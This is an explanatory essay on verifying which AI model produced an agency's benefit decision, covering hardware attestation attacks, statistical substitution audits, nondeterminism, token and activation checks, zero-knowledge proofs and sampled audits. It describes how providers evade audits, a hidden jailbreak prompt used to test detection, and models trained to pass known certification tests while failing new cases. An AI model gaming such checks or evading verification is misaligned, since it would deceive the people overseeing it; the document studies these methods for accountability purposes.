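An agency could run each claim on both an Intel and an AMD server, so that a forger would need two successful attacks. But one team has broken both makers' protection with the same cheap equipment, and using two makers adds little protection if one contractor owns both servers.

Using separate operators helps more. *Physical integrity* argues that when several operators run the same task, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another's answer differs. But each additional operator that holds the confidential rubric increases the risk of a leak. The agency would also have to have every operator use the same run settings, and even then two honest machines may round numbers differently and disagree on a close case.

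A lasting repair would require changing the circuits that encrypt the processor's memory. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot do this through a microcode update, and the researchers expect the attack to remain viable for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware. Intel offers a memory-integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but both generations are on its list of processors affected by TEE.fail. Intel's 2026 Platform Security Report promotes TDX Connect, which extends protection from the processor to attached devices such as GPUs. TDX Connect addresses the link to those devices, so it does not fix the weakness in the processor's own memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits.

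Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The 16-gigabyte model in the earlier example would need about 30 times as much. Server TEEs support up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues say combining this capacity with the older protection needs further research. A separate project, the Trustless TEE Initiative, is working on chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon. Probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The research programme for the signing component alone is due to take four years.

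## Testing for model substitution from the outputs alone

If a tribunal doubts the contractor's hardware, its expert can still send questions to the service and compare the replies with those of the approved model. This requires no attestation and no help from the contractor, but it only shows how the service behaves now. To investigate the refusal of 3 March, the expert has to run the approved model on that claim again, which is possible only if the agency kept a detailed enough record of the original run.

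### Cheaper models and how to look for them

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied model substitution by commercial providers, whose customers see only the questions and the answers. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper showed that providers could evade detection by quantizing the model, substituting another model on only some requests, chosen at random, or treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones.

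The crudest test is to ask the model what it is, which takes very few queries. According to Zhu and colleagues, however, Cai's group showed that this test misses changes in size, version or precision. A compressed copy of version 2.3 would presumably give the same name as the original.

An auditor can also give the service a benchmark, a fixed set of exam-like questions, and compare its score with the published one. But a compressed model may score almost as well as the original, and a provider can recognise well-known questions. The auditor could instead train a classifier, a program that learns to tell models apart by their style. This method needs very many queries, and Cai and colleagues found that it failed to identify quantization.

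Comparing output distributions is more sensitive. The auditor collects many answers and tests whether the approved model would have produced the same mix. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, and an auditor with a copy of the weights can compare these with the probabilities she computes herself.

The revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and tests on token probabilities fail because those probabilities vary slightly in normal operation. The paper recommends TEEs instead, but since TEE.fail, that advice is little help to a claimant who suspects someone with physical access to the server.

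A provider can defeat a test that relies only on outputs by adapting to the audit, because it decides which model answers each request. It can send the auditor's questions to the genuine model if they stand out, or otherwise use the substitute so rarely that the answers look right overall. *API-TAIL* (2026), a detection method, treats such partial substitution as the hard case because it saves money while leaving most answers unchanged.

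### Comparing two piles of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the statistical approach. An auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, using the same prompts and settings. She then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character.

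Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 30 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 30, and an answer from the trusted copy matches one from the service at only 24. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12. If the same model produced both sets of answers, it should be close to 0. To check whether 12 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give 12 or more, she concludes that the models differ.

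Gao and colleagues tried this on five models, asking each to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With 250 answers, an average of ten per passage, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected most swaps between different models in every trial, but detected a swap between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 in only 75 per cent. A contractor who wants to save money would probably make this kind of swap, to a smaller model from the same family.

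The test also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test passages came from an encyclopaedia. It could therefore help detect that a contractor had retrained the approved model to refuse more claims, which a comparison of ancestry could not reveal.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, so fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. Each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, another company's model, did.

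These results describe the services as they were two years ago. Failing a test did not prove fraud, because the provider might have quantized the model, added a watermark or misapplied a sampling setting. Only two of the companies had disclosed such changes. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

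### The rank-based uniformity test

Gao and colleagues' test asks the same question several times, which a suspicious provider might notice. Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to send each prompt only once and to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. It has five steps:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service and saves the answer.
2. She runs the same prompt 100 times on her own copy of the approved model.
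3. She scores all 101 answers. For each token in an answer, her copy ranks every possible token from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks, so an answer made entirely of the model's first choices scores 0.
4. She finds where the service's answer falls among the other 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. A random number breaks ties.
5. She repeats this with 100 different prompts.

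If the service runs the approved model, its answer is as likely to land in one position as another, so the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute might choose unlikely tokens more often, which would push the positions towards 1. To measure the departure from an even spread, Zhu and colleagues sort the n positions from lowest to highest, r₁ to rₙ, and calculate the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

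ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four prompts, the ideal positions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. A service with positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 has an ω² of about 0.02, while one with positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 has an ω² of about 0.61. The auditor rejects the service if the genuine model would produce an ω² that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that used a substitute for anything from none to all of their requests, and averaged the detection rate over that whole range. They gave the MMD test the same budget of 100 queries:

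| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | About 89% | 77–80% |

The rank-based test flags an honest service up to 5 per cent of the time, so a detection rate of 5 per cent is no better than chance. A contractor could therefore compress Mistral or Gemma from 16 bits to 8, halving the memory the weights need, with little risk that this audit would detect the change.

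In the last row of the table, the weights are genuine, but the provider has added a secret instruction meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. The test detects the change in the model's behaviour, which is useful to a claimant who suspects that somebody rewrote the prompt template. Because the test also detects changes like this, the tribunal cannot tell from a failed test whether the weights or the run settings were wrong.

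Zhu and colleagues then tried the tests on live services. Llama-3.2-3B differed from the reference copy in 96 per cent of trials at the provider Nebius and 99 per cent at Novita. When they ran the same model themselves on a different type of GPU, the figure was 9 per cent, so hardware alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

Lawyers should treat a flag from these tests with caution, because a small formatting difference can cause one. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral at Hugging Face, the MMD test flagged the service in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in 19 per cent. They traced the discrepancy to a missing space at the start of each answer, which had shifted every character by one position. When they put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21 per cent.

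The rank-based test requires a trusted copy of the weights, so an auditor can use it for Llama but not for a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Zhu and colleagues also did not test it against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

### Honest settings that look like substitution

Providers choose their own temperature, word penalties, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* warns that an auditor who compares a service with a single reference set-up will mistake these choices for substitution.

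*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures how often this could happen with one test. It compared the flag rate for a different model with the rates for changes of settings on the same model:

| Change in the service | Flagged as substitution |
|---|---|
| Different model | 78% |
| Same model, small change of temperature | 8% |
| Same model, large change of temperature | 30% |
| Same model, always choosing the likeliest token | 60% |
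| Same model, reasoning effort switched between minimum and high | 61% |

The test distinguishes a different model from a small change in temperature. But a flag is only about 1.3 times as likely with a different model as with a change in reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model works on a problem before answering. If the contractor says it only lowered the effort to save money, a flag gives the tribunal little reason to disbelieve it. The claimant could still object that the agency had tested the model at the higher effort.

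When the weights are secret, an auditor can sometimes use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does this for "shadow APIs", which claim to offer well-known commercial models through unofficial channels. At one such service, the answers labelled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed statistically from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test would not certify that a service supplies the model it advertises, because the test covers only the answers collected. The method also cannot independently check OpenAI itself, because OpenAI's service is the reference.

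An outside auditor usually arrives after the event. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes an auditor who typically sees only what the ordinary interface shows and has no control over the prompts, the sampling or the provider's internal logs. A tribunal's expert is better placed in one respect, because the tribunal may be able to order the agency to hand over its records. With those records, she can try to repeat the run.

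### Why the same model can give different answers

Even with the right records, the model may not produce the same text again. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0. Near 100 million, the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so the 1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum. But 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1, because the large numbers cancel first.

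A language model does an enormous number of such additions for each token. The differences are usually tiny, but if "refuse" and "grant" have almost equal scores, one can change which word scores higher, and the model then bases the rest of its output on a different word.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the main cause of this variation is batch size. In the explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with demand, which changes the order in which numbers are added. In a very close case, a recommendation could therefore depend on how busy the server was. A common earlier explanation was that a GPU's many processing units finish in an unpredictable order, but the post argues that this isn't the main cause,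 because the calculation a model uses to score the next token normally gives the same result when the server repeats it exactly.

Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting, on a model with 235 billion weights, gave 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect the answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they write out long chains of intermediate steps, and a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain.

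One remedy is to change the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU. Thinking Machines released batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. According to a contributor's summary in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the company's post, repeated runs gave the same output, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

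A benefit agency could probably accept that delay. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the expert would then only have to run the model once and check that the output was identical. But this works only if she uses the same model, software and type of GPU, so the agency would have to record all three and somebody would need to have a suitable GPU years later.

### Checking a recorded answer token by token

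Without such kernels, the expert needs a check that can detect a substituted model despite rounding differences. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, she feeds the model the original input and the recorded text together, and at each position compares the recorded token with the one the model would have chosen there. Because each comparison uses the recorded text rather than a newly generated recommendation, one changed word does not alter everything after it. This is also several times faster than generating new text.

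The method depends on the random seed. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed fixes those numbers, so an expert who has it can recreate them. Suppose "refuse" has a score of 2.00 and a random number of 0.30, for a total of 2.30, while "grant" has 1.95 and 0.31, for a total of 2.26. The expert's copy of the model chooses "refuse". If the record has "grant", the totals differ by only 0.04, which rounding might explain. If the score for "grant" were 0.50 instead, its total would be 0.81 and the difference 1.49, which would suggest that a different model, different settings or a later edit had produced the word.

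The verifier decides how large a gap is acceptable by measuring the gaps between honest runs on trusted machines. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. When the provider and the verifier used the same seed, over 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. They then introduced faults on purpose and set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent.

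For the two smaller models, the test detected compression to 4 bits or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. A subtler change, storing some intermediate values at 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 for 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, on the usual scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The faults tested did not include replacing the whole model, which should normally produce larger gaps than compression.

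The largest model was harder to check across different hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU as honest, the basic test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, though combining the gaps differently restored much of its power. They also left one honest software package out of the main comparison for this model because it produced gaps as large as those from one of their deliberate faults. Deciding which variations count as honest is therefore partly a matter of judgment. In a dispute, the contractor would want a broader definition than the claimant, so the tribunal should ask how the expert set the limit and whether she set it before looking at the disputed record.

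These results are much better than Cai and colleagues' conclusions about software methods would suggest, but they require more cooperation, because the provider has to share the seed and the verifier needs the weights. Without the seed, the expert can still measure how probable the recorded words were under the approved model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, including compression, and that a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

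The length of the record also matters. Three hundred tokens is a little over 200 English words, but the printout in the benefit case contains only the words "Recommendation: refuse". Karvonen and colleagues often found that over 95 per cent of tokens still matched the approved configuration when the fault was minor, so a match on one word would prove very little. An agency that wants its records to be checkable should keep the model's full reasons. The expert could also combine all the recommendations that the same server produced on 3 March. This might give her enough text to tell what the server was running that day, although a contractor that swapped the model for only a few claims could still go undetected.

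An official who wanted a refusal could still try different seeds until one produced it, and the recorded run would pass the check. The agency could prevent this by fixing the seed in advance, for example by calculating it from the claim number.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A server can also save some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. These numbers contain far more information than the final words, so a verifier needs less text. *TOPLOC* (2025) keeps the largest values from one of the model's layers, with their positions, and compresses them into a short code. The verifier runs the model on the recorded text, recomputes the values and checks that they match the saved ones in size and digits, within set limits.

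Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses the same limit for all models. When they adjusted the limit for each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit quantization from only a few tokens. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, needed two tokens and 25 to 75 per cent less data than existing methods, which typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token. At 20 bytes per token, the fingerprints for a 1,000-token recommendation would take up only 20 kilobytes.

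Both methods have a weakness that matters more to a tribunal than to a customer. A fingerprint shows that the approved model produces these internal values when it processes the text, but not that the model generated the text. An employee could write new reasons by hand in October, run them through the approved model and save a valid fingerprint. An outside timestamp from March would rule out that forgery, but not one made on the day of the decision.

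Fingerprints are better evidence against a contractor who wants to save money. To produce a valid fingerprint for a cheaper model's answer, the contractor would have to run the expensive model on the same text, which would cancel most of the saving.

### A test today and a decision last year

If the expert tests the service in November and it passes, the contractor may still have used a compressed model in March and gone back to the approved one in June. If the service fails, the contractor may have switched models after the claimant was refused.

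Temporary faults can also occur without any dishonesty. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and prevented its software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Chinese or Thai characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. A test after the repair would have found nothing wrong, even though people who used the service during those weeks would have received worse answers.

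Even a test on the right day gives only a probability for an individual case. If an auditor proved that the contractor had sent one claim in ten to a cheaper model in March, the woman's claim would still have a nine in ten chance of having gone to the right model. The finding could justify ending the contract or ordering the agency to produce its logs, but it would not by itself show that a substitute model had advised on her claim.

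What the expert can say about the claim itself depends on what the agency kept:

| Kept from 3 March | What the expert can find out |
|---|---|
| The printout only | Nothing about which model produced it |
| The printout and the weights | How the approved model behaves on other claims |
| The above, plus the exact input and all run settings except the seed | How likely the approved model was to recommend refusal |
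| The above, plus the seed and details of the hardware | Whether the recorded text is what the approved model would have written, allowing for rounding |

The input has to be exact, down to the text that the software extracted from the medical reports. If the agency kept only the reports, a later version of the extraction software might produce different text and change the answer. A claimant whose exact input is gone is in the same position as the air traffic controllers in *Banks*.

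If the record is complete, re-execution has an advantage over attestation because the expert can run the model on her own machine and need not trust the contractor's hardware. But the agency could have assembled the record later. In October, an employee could have removed the second medical report, run the approved model on the remaining input and backdated the result. The expert's output would then match the recorded text on every token. Timestamps from an outside party on the input, settings and output would expose the backdating if the agency had obtained them in March.

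Re-execution can also help show whether a substitution changed the recommendation. Suppose the contractor admits that a 4-bit model handled the claim. The expert can run the approved 16-bit model on the same input, many times if its output is partly random. If it recommends refusal in 98 runs out of 100, the substitution probably did not change the advice. If it recommends a grant in 70 of them, the woman has a much stronger argument that the 4-bit model harmed her.

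None of this is possible for an agency that uses a vendor's secret model, unless the vendor repeats the run or lets the expert do so under a confidentiality order. The vendor may also have retired the version that ran in March, if neither the law nor its contract required it to keep old versions. It could have offered cryptographic proofs for a random sample of its requests, but these would help the claimant only if the sample included her request.

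## Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

An agency that keeps its model secret cannot give the weights to a claimant's expert to re-run the model. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agency instead commit to a decision rule in advance and then prove, case by case, that it had followed the rule, without disclosing it. They call the aim procedural regularity, meaning that an agency decides every case under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently.

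Publishing the rule would often be a poor alternative. Tax cheats could study a published rule for choosing audits, and someone who read it could still wonder whether the agency had applied it in her case.

### Three sealed envelopes

A cryptographic commitment fixes a document's contents without revealing them. A simple way to make one is to hash the document together with a long random number. Without that number, short documents would be easy to guess. If the agency published a plain hash of its recommendation, anyone could hash "refuse" and "grant" and see which matched.

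In the benefit case, the agency would make three commitments. In January it computes A from the weights of version 2.3 and the prompt template, and publishes A somewhere with a reliable date, such as an official gazette. On 3 March it computes B from the claim form and the two medical reports, and C from the recommendation. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the input in B, gives the result in C. The proof must convince an honest checker if the statement is true, not convince her if it is false, and reveal nothing beyond the statement's truth.

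The agency could open B and C for the woman, because they concern her, and keep A sealed. If the second medical report was missing from B, she would see that. If she sued, a court could order the agency to open A in confidence. She could also compare her A with another claimant's to check whether the agency had used the same rule for both.

An agency might refuse to open a commitment, or might have destroyed the file it committed to. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the contents were unfavorable to the agency, as US courts may already do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. A proof supplied on the day of the decision reduces this risk, because the agency could not have produced it without a real rule and a real input.

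If the model chooses words partly at random, the agency must also account for the random seed. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving the seed from several sources, such as a number the claimant writes on her form, a value the agency committed to earlier and an identifier the agency cannot change. They warn that an agency could still seek the results it wants by changing the order in which it processes cases.

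*Accountable Algorithms* applied these ideas to the US diversity visa lottery. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* later applied them to secret surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments and prove that their actions were consistent with those commitments. Applying these ideas to a language model is much harder because a single answer takes billions of calculations.

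### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems need exact whole numbers, but models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary from run to run. Engineers therefore convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.75 becomes 192 and an input of 0.5 becomes 128. Their product is 24,576. Dividing by 256 restores the scale and gives 96, which stands for 0.375.

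The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 17, then 5 × 7 = 35 would count as 1, and a cheat could prove the false claim that 5 × 7 = 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every quantity so that no equation can wrap around.

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. With weights 3 and −2 and inputs 5 and 4, the output is 7, and the corresponding constraint is (3 × 5) + (−2 × 4) − 7 = 0. A large model produces a huge number of these constraints, so the verifier needs a way to check them together.

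Suppose the correct outputs are 7 and 9. The prover can encode them as the line 7 + 2r, which equals 7 when r = 0 and 9 when r = 1. A cheat who claims 7 and 10 has the line 7 + 3r. The two lines meet only at r = 0, so a randomly chosen r almost always exposes the difference. For a list of 2ⁿ numbers, the encoding uses n variables:

f̃(r) = Σ f(x) × Π [rⱼxⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − xⱼ)]

Here x runs over all strings of n zeros and ones, and f(x) is the number stored at position x. Solberg's system draws each r from about 2¹²⁴ possible values. A procedure called sumcheck uses the same idea to check a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms.

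The prover must commit to its numbers before it learns the random challenge r, but no tribunal was present on 3 March to choose r. The prover's software therefore computes r by hashing everything it has committed to so far. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir method, makes the proof a file that anyone can check months later.

Some steps in a model, such as rounding, normalisation and softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), are not sums or products. Provers usually handle these steps with a public table that lists each permitted input with its output, and they show that every pair they used is in the table. Solberg's table has about 67 million rows. The prover needs about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights.

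The proof must also show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer, linked by hashes, while Solberg's prover starts at the answer and works back to the prompt. In both designs, the verifier checks that the weights used in the proof match a published commitment.

The prover uses weights converted to whole numbers, so that commitment will not match the hash in the agency's January minute if the minute refers to the original 16-bit files. Solberg's conversion program always gives the same result from the same files, so an expert with the approved weights could repeat the conversion and compare. If the weights are secret, someone she trusts would have to do this for her.

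### What the verifier learns

Solberg writes the statement as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact whole-number procedure, W is the committed weights, x is the prompt, r is now the sampling seed, and y is the answer. An expert who accepts the proof learns that running F on W, x and r gives y. She does not need to see the weights or trust the chip maker, and a stolen hardware key would not help a forger.

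Like re-execution, the proof does not show when the computation ran or whether the agency discarded other runs. Only a commitment to the input, published or timestamped in March, would expose a later change to the file.

Because a proof can be generated after the decision, an agency could wait and prove only the decisions that people appealed. This would avoid most of the computation, but the agency would need to have made its commitments in March and kept the exact input, the seed and the converted weights.

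Systems also differ in how much of the answer they prove. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, checks only one token of a request by default. According to Solberg, an optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but a token can pass without being the model's first choice. A reply also passes if its end has been cut off, so an official could shorten "Refuse, unless the second report confirms the injury" to "Refuse". Solberg's system proves every generated token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

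FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) explains. Anyone who checks the proof still needs the prompt, so a grants agency with a confidential rubric in its prompt could not let applicants check the proof without revealing the rubric. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. His system is meant for models with public weights, or for auditors.

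Both systems prove inference by a whole-number version of the model, which may give different answers from the ordinary floating-point version. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An honest agency that used ordinary software could therefore fail a later check that requires an exact match.

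Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. As with a compressed model, the conversion could still alter the decision in a borderline case, so the agency would have to run the whole-number version from the start and test it on benefit claims.

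### What a proof costs

zkLLM, published in 2024, was the first system to prove inference for models of this kind at scale. It handled models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes per inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for zkLLM on a smaller model. *ZKTorch* (2025) compares its speed with that of ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system. Qu, Sun and colleagues took a more specialised approach in *zkGPT*, and Solberg gives their proving time. The FlashProve figures come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

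| System | Model | Proving time | Main memory | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 117 million weights | 3,601 s | – | – | 19 s |
| ZKTorch (2025) | GPT-2 | 599 s | – | – | 12 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 s | – | – | – |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s | – | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | Up to 188 GB | 141 MB | 19 s |
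| Sable (2026) | Same model, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | Up to 188 GB | – | – |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request, in batches | 260–290 GB | 19 MB | 17 s |

The rows are not directly comparable because the hardware and the amount of text differ. FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average over batches of 24 requests, and a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so proving its output takes less computation than its size suggests. Still, the progress is large. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

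Proving an inference still takes far more computing resources than running the model. Solberg reports a ratio of 41 to 50 times, measured against his own serving software. Help Net Security reports 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, measured against a widely used serving program. Hardware attestation needs far fewer resources, but it depends on keys that an operator with physical access may be able to steal.

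The price may be tolerable for an agency with a modest number of claims. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 10,000 claims would cost $640, occupy one GPU for nearly 11 days and produce about 1.4 terabytes of proofs. The cost would be negligible if the agency proved only contested decisions.

File length may be a more serious obstacle. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words, too few for a claim form and two medical reports. Solberg's longest test used 16,384 tokens, which would probably be enough for the woman's file but not for someone with years of hospital records.

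A court would also have to trust the checking software. Anthropic wrote two verifiers for FlashProve, one slow and one fast. It used the Lean proof assistant to show that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by FlashProve's security theorem. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. A tribunal with only one proof to check could use the slow verifier. However, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

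The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described industry systems of this kind as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary high-volume serving. The November results are much faster, but the description still seems right. According to Ticong, Anthropic labels FlashProve an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plan to include it in its commercial services. Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs in 2025, so an agency would have to archive its proofs together with the exact verifier that checks them.

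### Checking a random sample

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed by generating proofs for only a few requests. They reason that a provider who substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do it often, so an auditor who checks requests at random will eventually catch the substitution.

In one scheme, an auditor poses as an ordinary customer. The server returns each answer with a commitment to the scores it gave the possible next tokens. The auditor reveals who she is and demands a proof only after she has received the commitment. The server then recomputes the answer at full precision, using weights it committed to at the outset, and proves how far the original scores were from the exact ones. Measuring the gap allows for honest rounding differences, so the provider can keep its ordinary floating-point software.

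The distances distinguish honest from dishonest servers well when the auditor has many answers. With Llama 3 70B, Guo and colleagues counted how often the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They differed by this much at 0.017 per cent of positions on an honest 16-bit server, 1.7 per cent on a server using 8-bit arithmetic, and 11 per cent when the server ran the 8-billion-weight model instead.

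Suppose a contractor substitutes the model on 1 per cent of requests and the auditor checks 300 at random. The chance that every checked request is genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one substitute.

This is also her chance of catching the contractor if each check is perfect, but checks on single answers are not. Guo and colleagues detected between 42 and 99 per cent of substituted answers, and only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of answers from a model run at 8 bits. If d is the detection rate, the chance of at least one detection in 300 checks falls to 1 − (1 − 0.01d)³⁰⁰:

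| Detection rate for a single bad answer | Chance of catching it in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 95% | 302 |
| 42% | 72% | 712 |
| 1.3% | 4% | About 23,000 |

Guo and colleagues mostly consider a provider that cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests, and they propose about 3,000 checks a day. That is trivial for a service with billions of requests, but a benefits agency might not receive 3,000 claims in a month.

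IMMACULATE slowed ordinary service by 1 per cent or less in tests. The prototype runs its checks inside a TEE on the main processor instead of using a zero-knowledge proof, and each check takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer took on a GPU. A contractor with physical access to that processor might be able to forge the result. The scheme could use a zero-knowledge proof instead, but this would take much more computation.

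The auditor must also remain unrecognised until the answer arrives. A contractor may be unable to tell an invented claim from a real one, but the agency could look up the claimant's name and find that no such person exists. The scheme assumes a provider who cheats for money, so it offers little protection against an official who changes the model once to refuse one particular person.

As with tests on outputs, passing every check does not prove which model produced an individual decision. If all 300 checks pass and each is reliable, the auditor can be fairly confident that model substitution affected no more than about 1 per cent of requests. In an agency that decides 50,000 claims a year, that could still affect 500 people.

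The woman needs a check of her own claim, which IMMACULATE might allow because the server sends a commitment with every answer and keeps the underlying data for a set period in case the user asks for an audit. At about a kilobyte per token, the data for a 1,000-token recommendation would take up only about a megabyte. The agency could require the contractor to keep it until the appeal deadline had passed.

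### A certified model that fails on new cases

Zero-knowledge proofs can also certify a model's quality. The provider commits to a model and proves that the model reached, for example, 99 per cent accuracy on an auditor's test cases. The provider later proves that each answer came from the same model. A claimant might conclude that a model with 99 per cent accuracy had assessed her claim.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may be wrong. The commitment prevents the provider from switching models after the audit, as intended. But a provider that knew the test cases beforehand could prepare training data to make a model do well on those cases and badly on others. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on new cases of the same kind.

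Similar attacks defeated certificates of fairness and of differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data. A standard statistical comparison of the training and test data did not expose the forgery. Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The papers on three of those six gave too little detail for a firm verdict, but they described audits with public data, which would leave the schemes open to attack.

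The schemes fail because they rely on conditions that the cryptography does not enforce. They assume that the provider finished its model before it saw the test, although companies commonly show providers the test data and cannot check which came first. They also treat success on one fixed set of cases as evidence about all later cases. Some also require genuine training data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which is not among the nine, assumes that the training data is authenticated and excludes forged data from its threat model. A court shown such a certificate should ask who authenticated the data.

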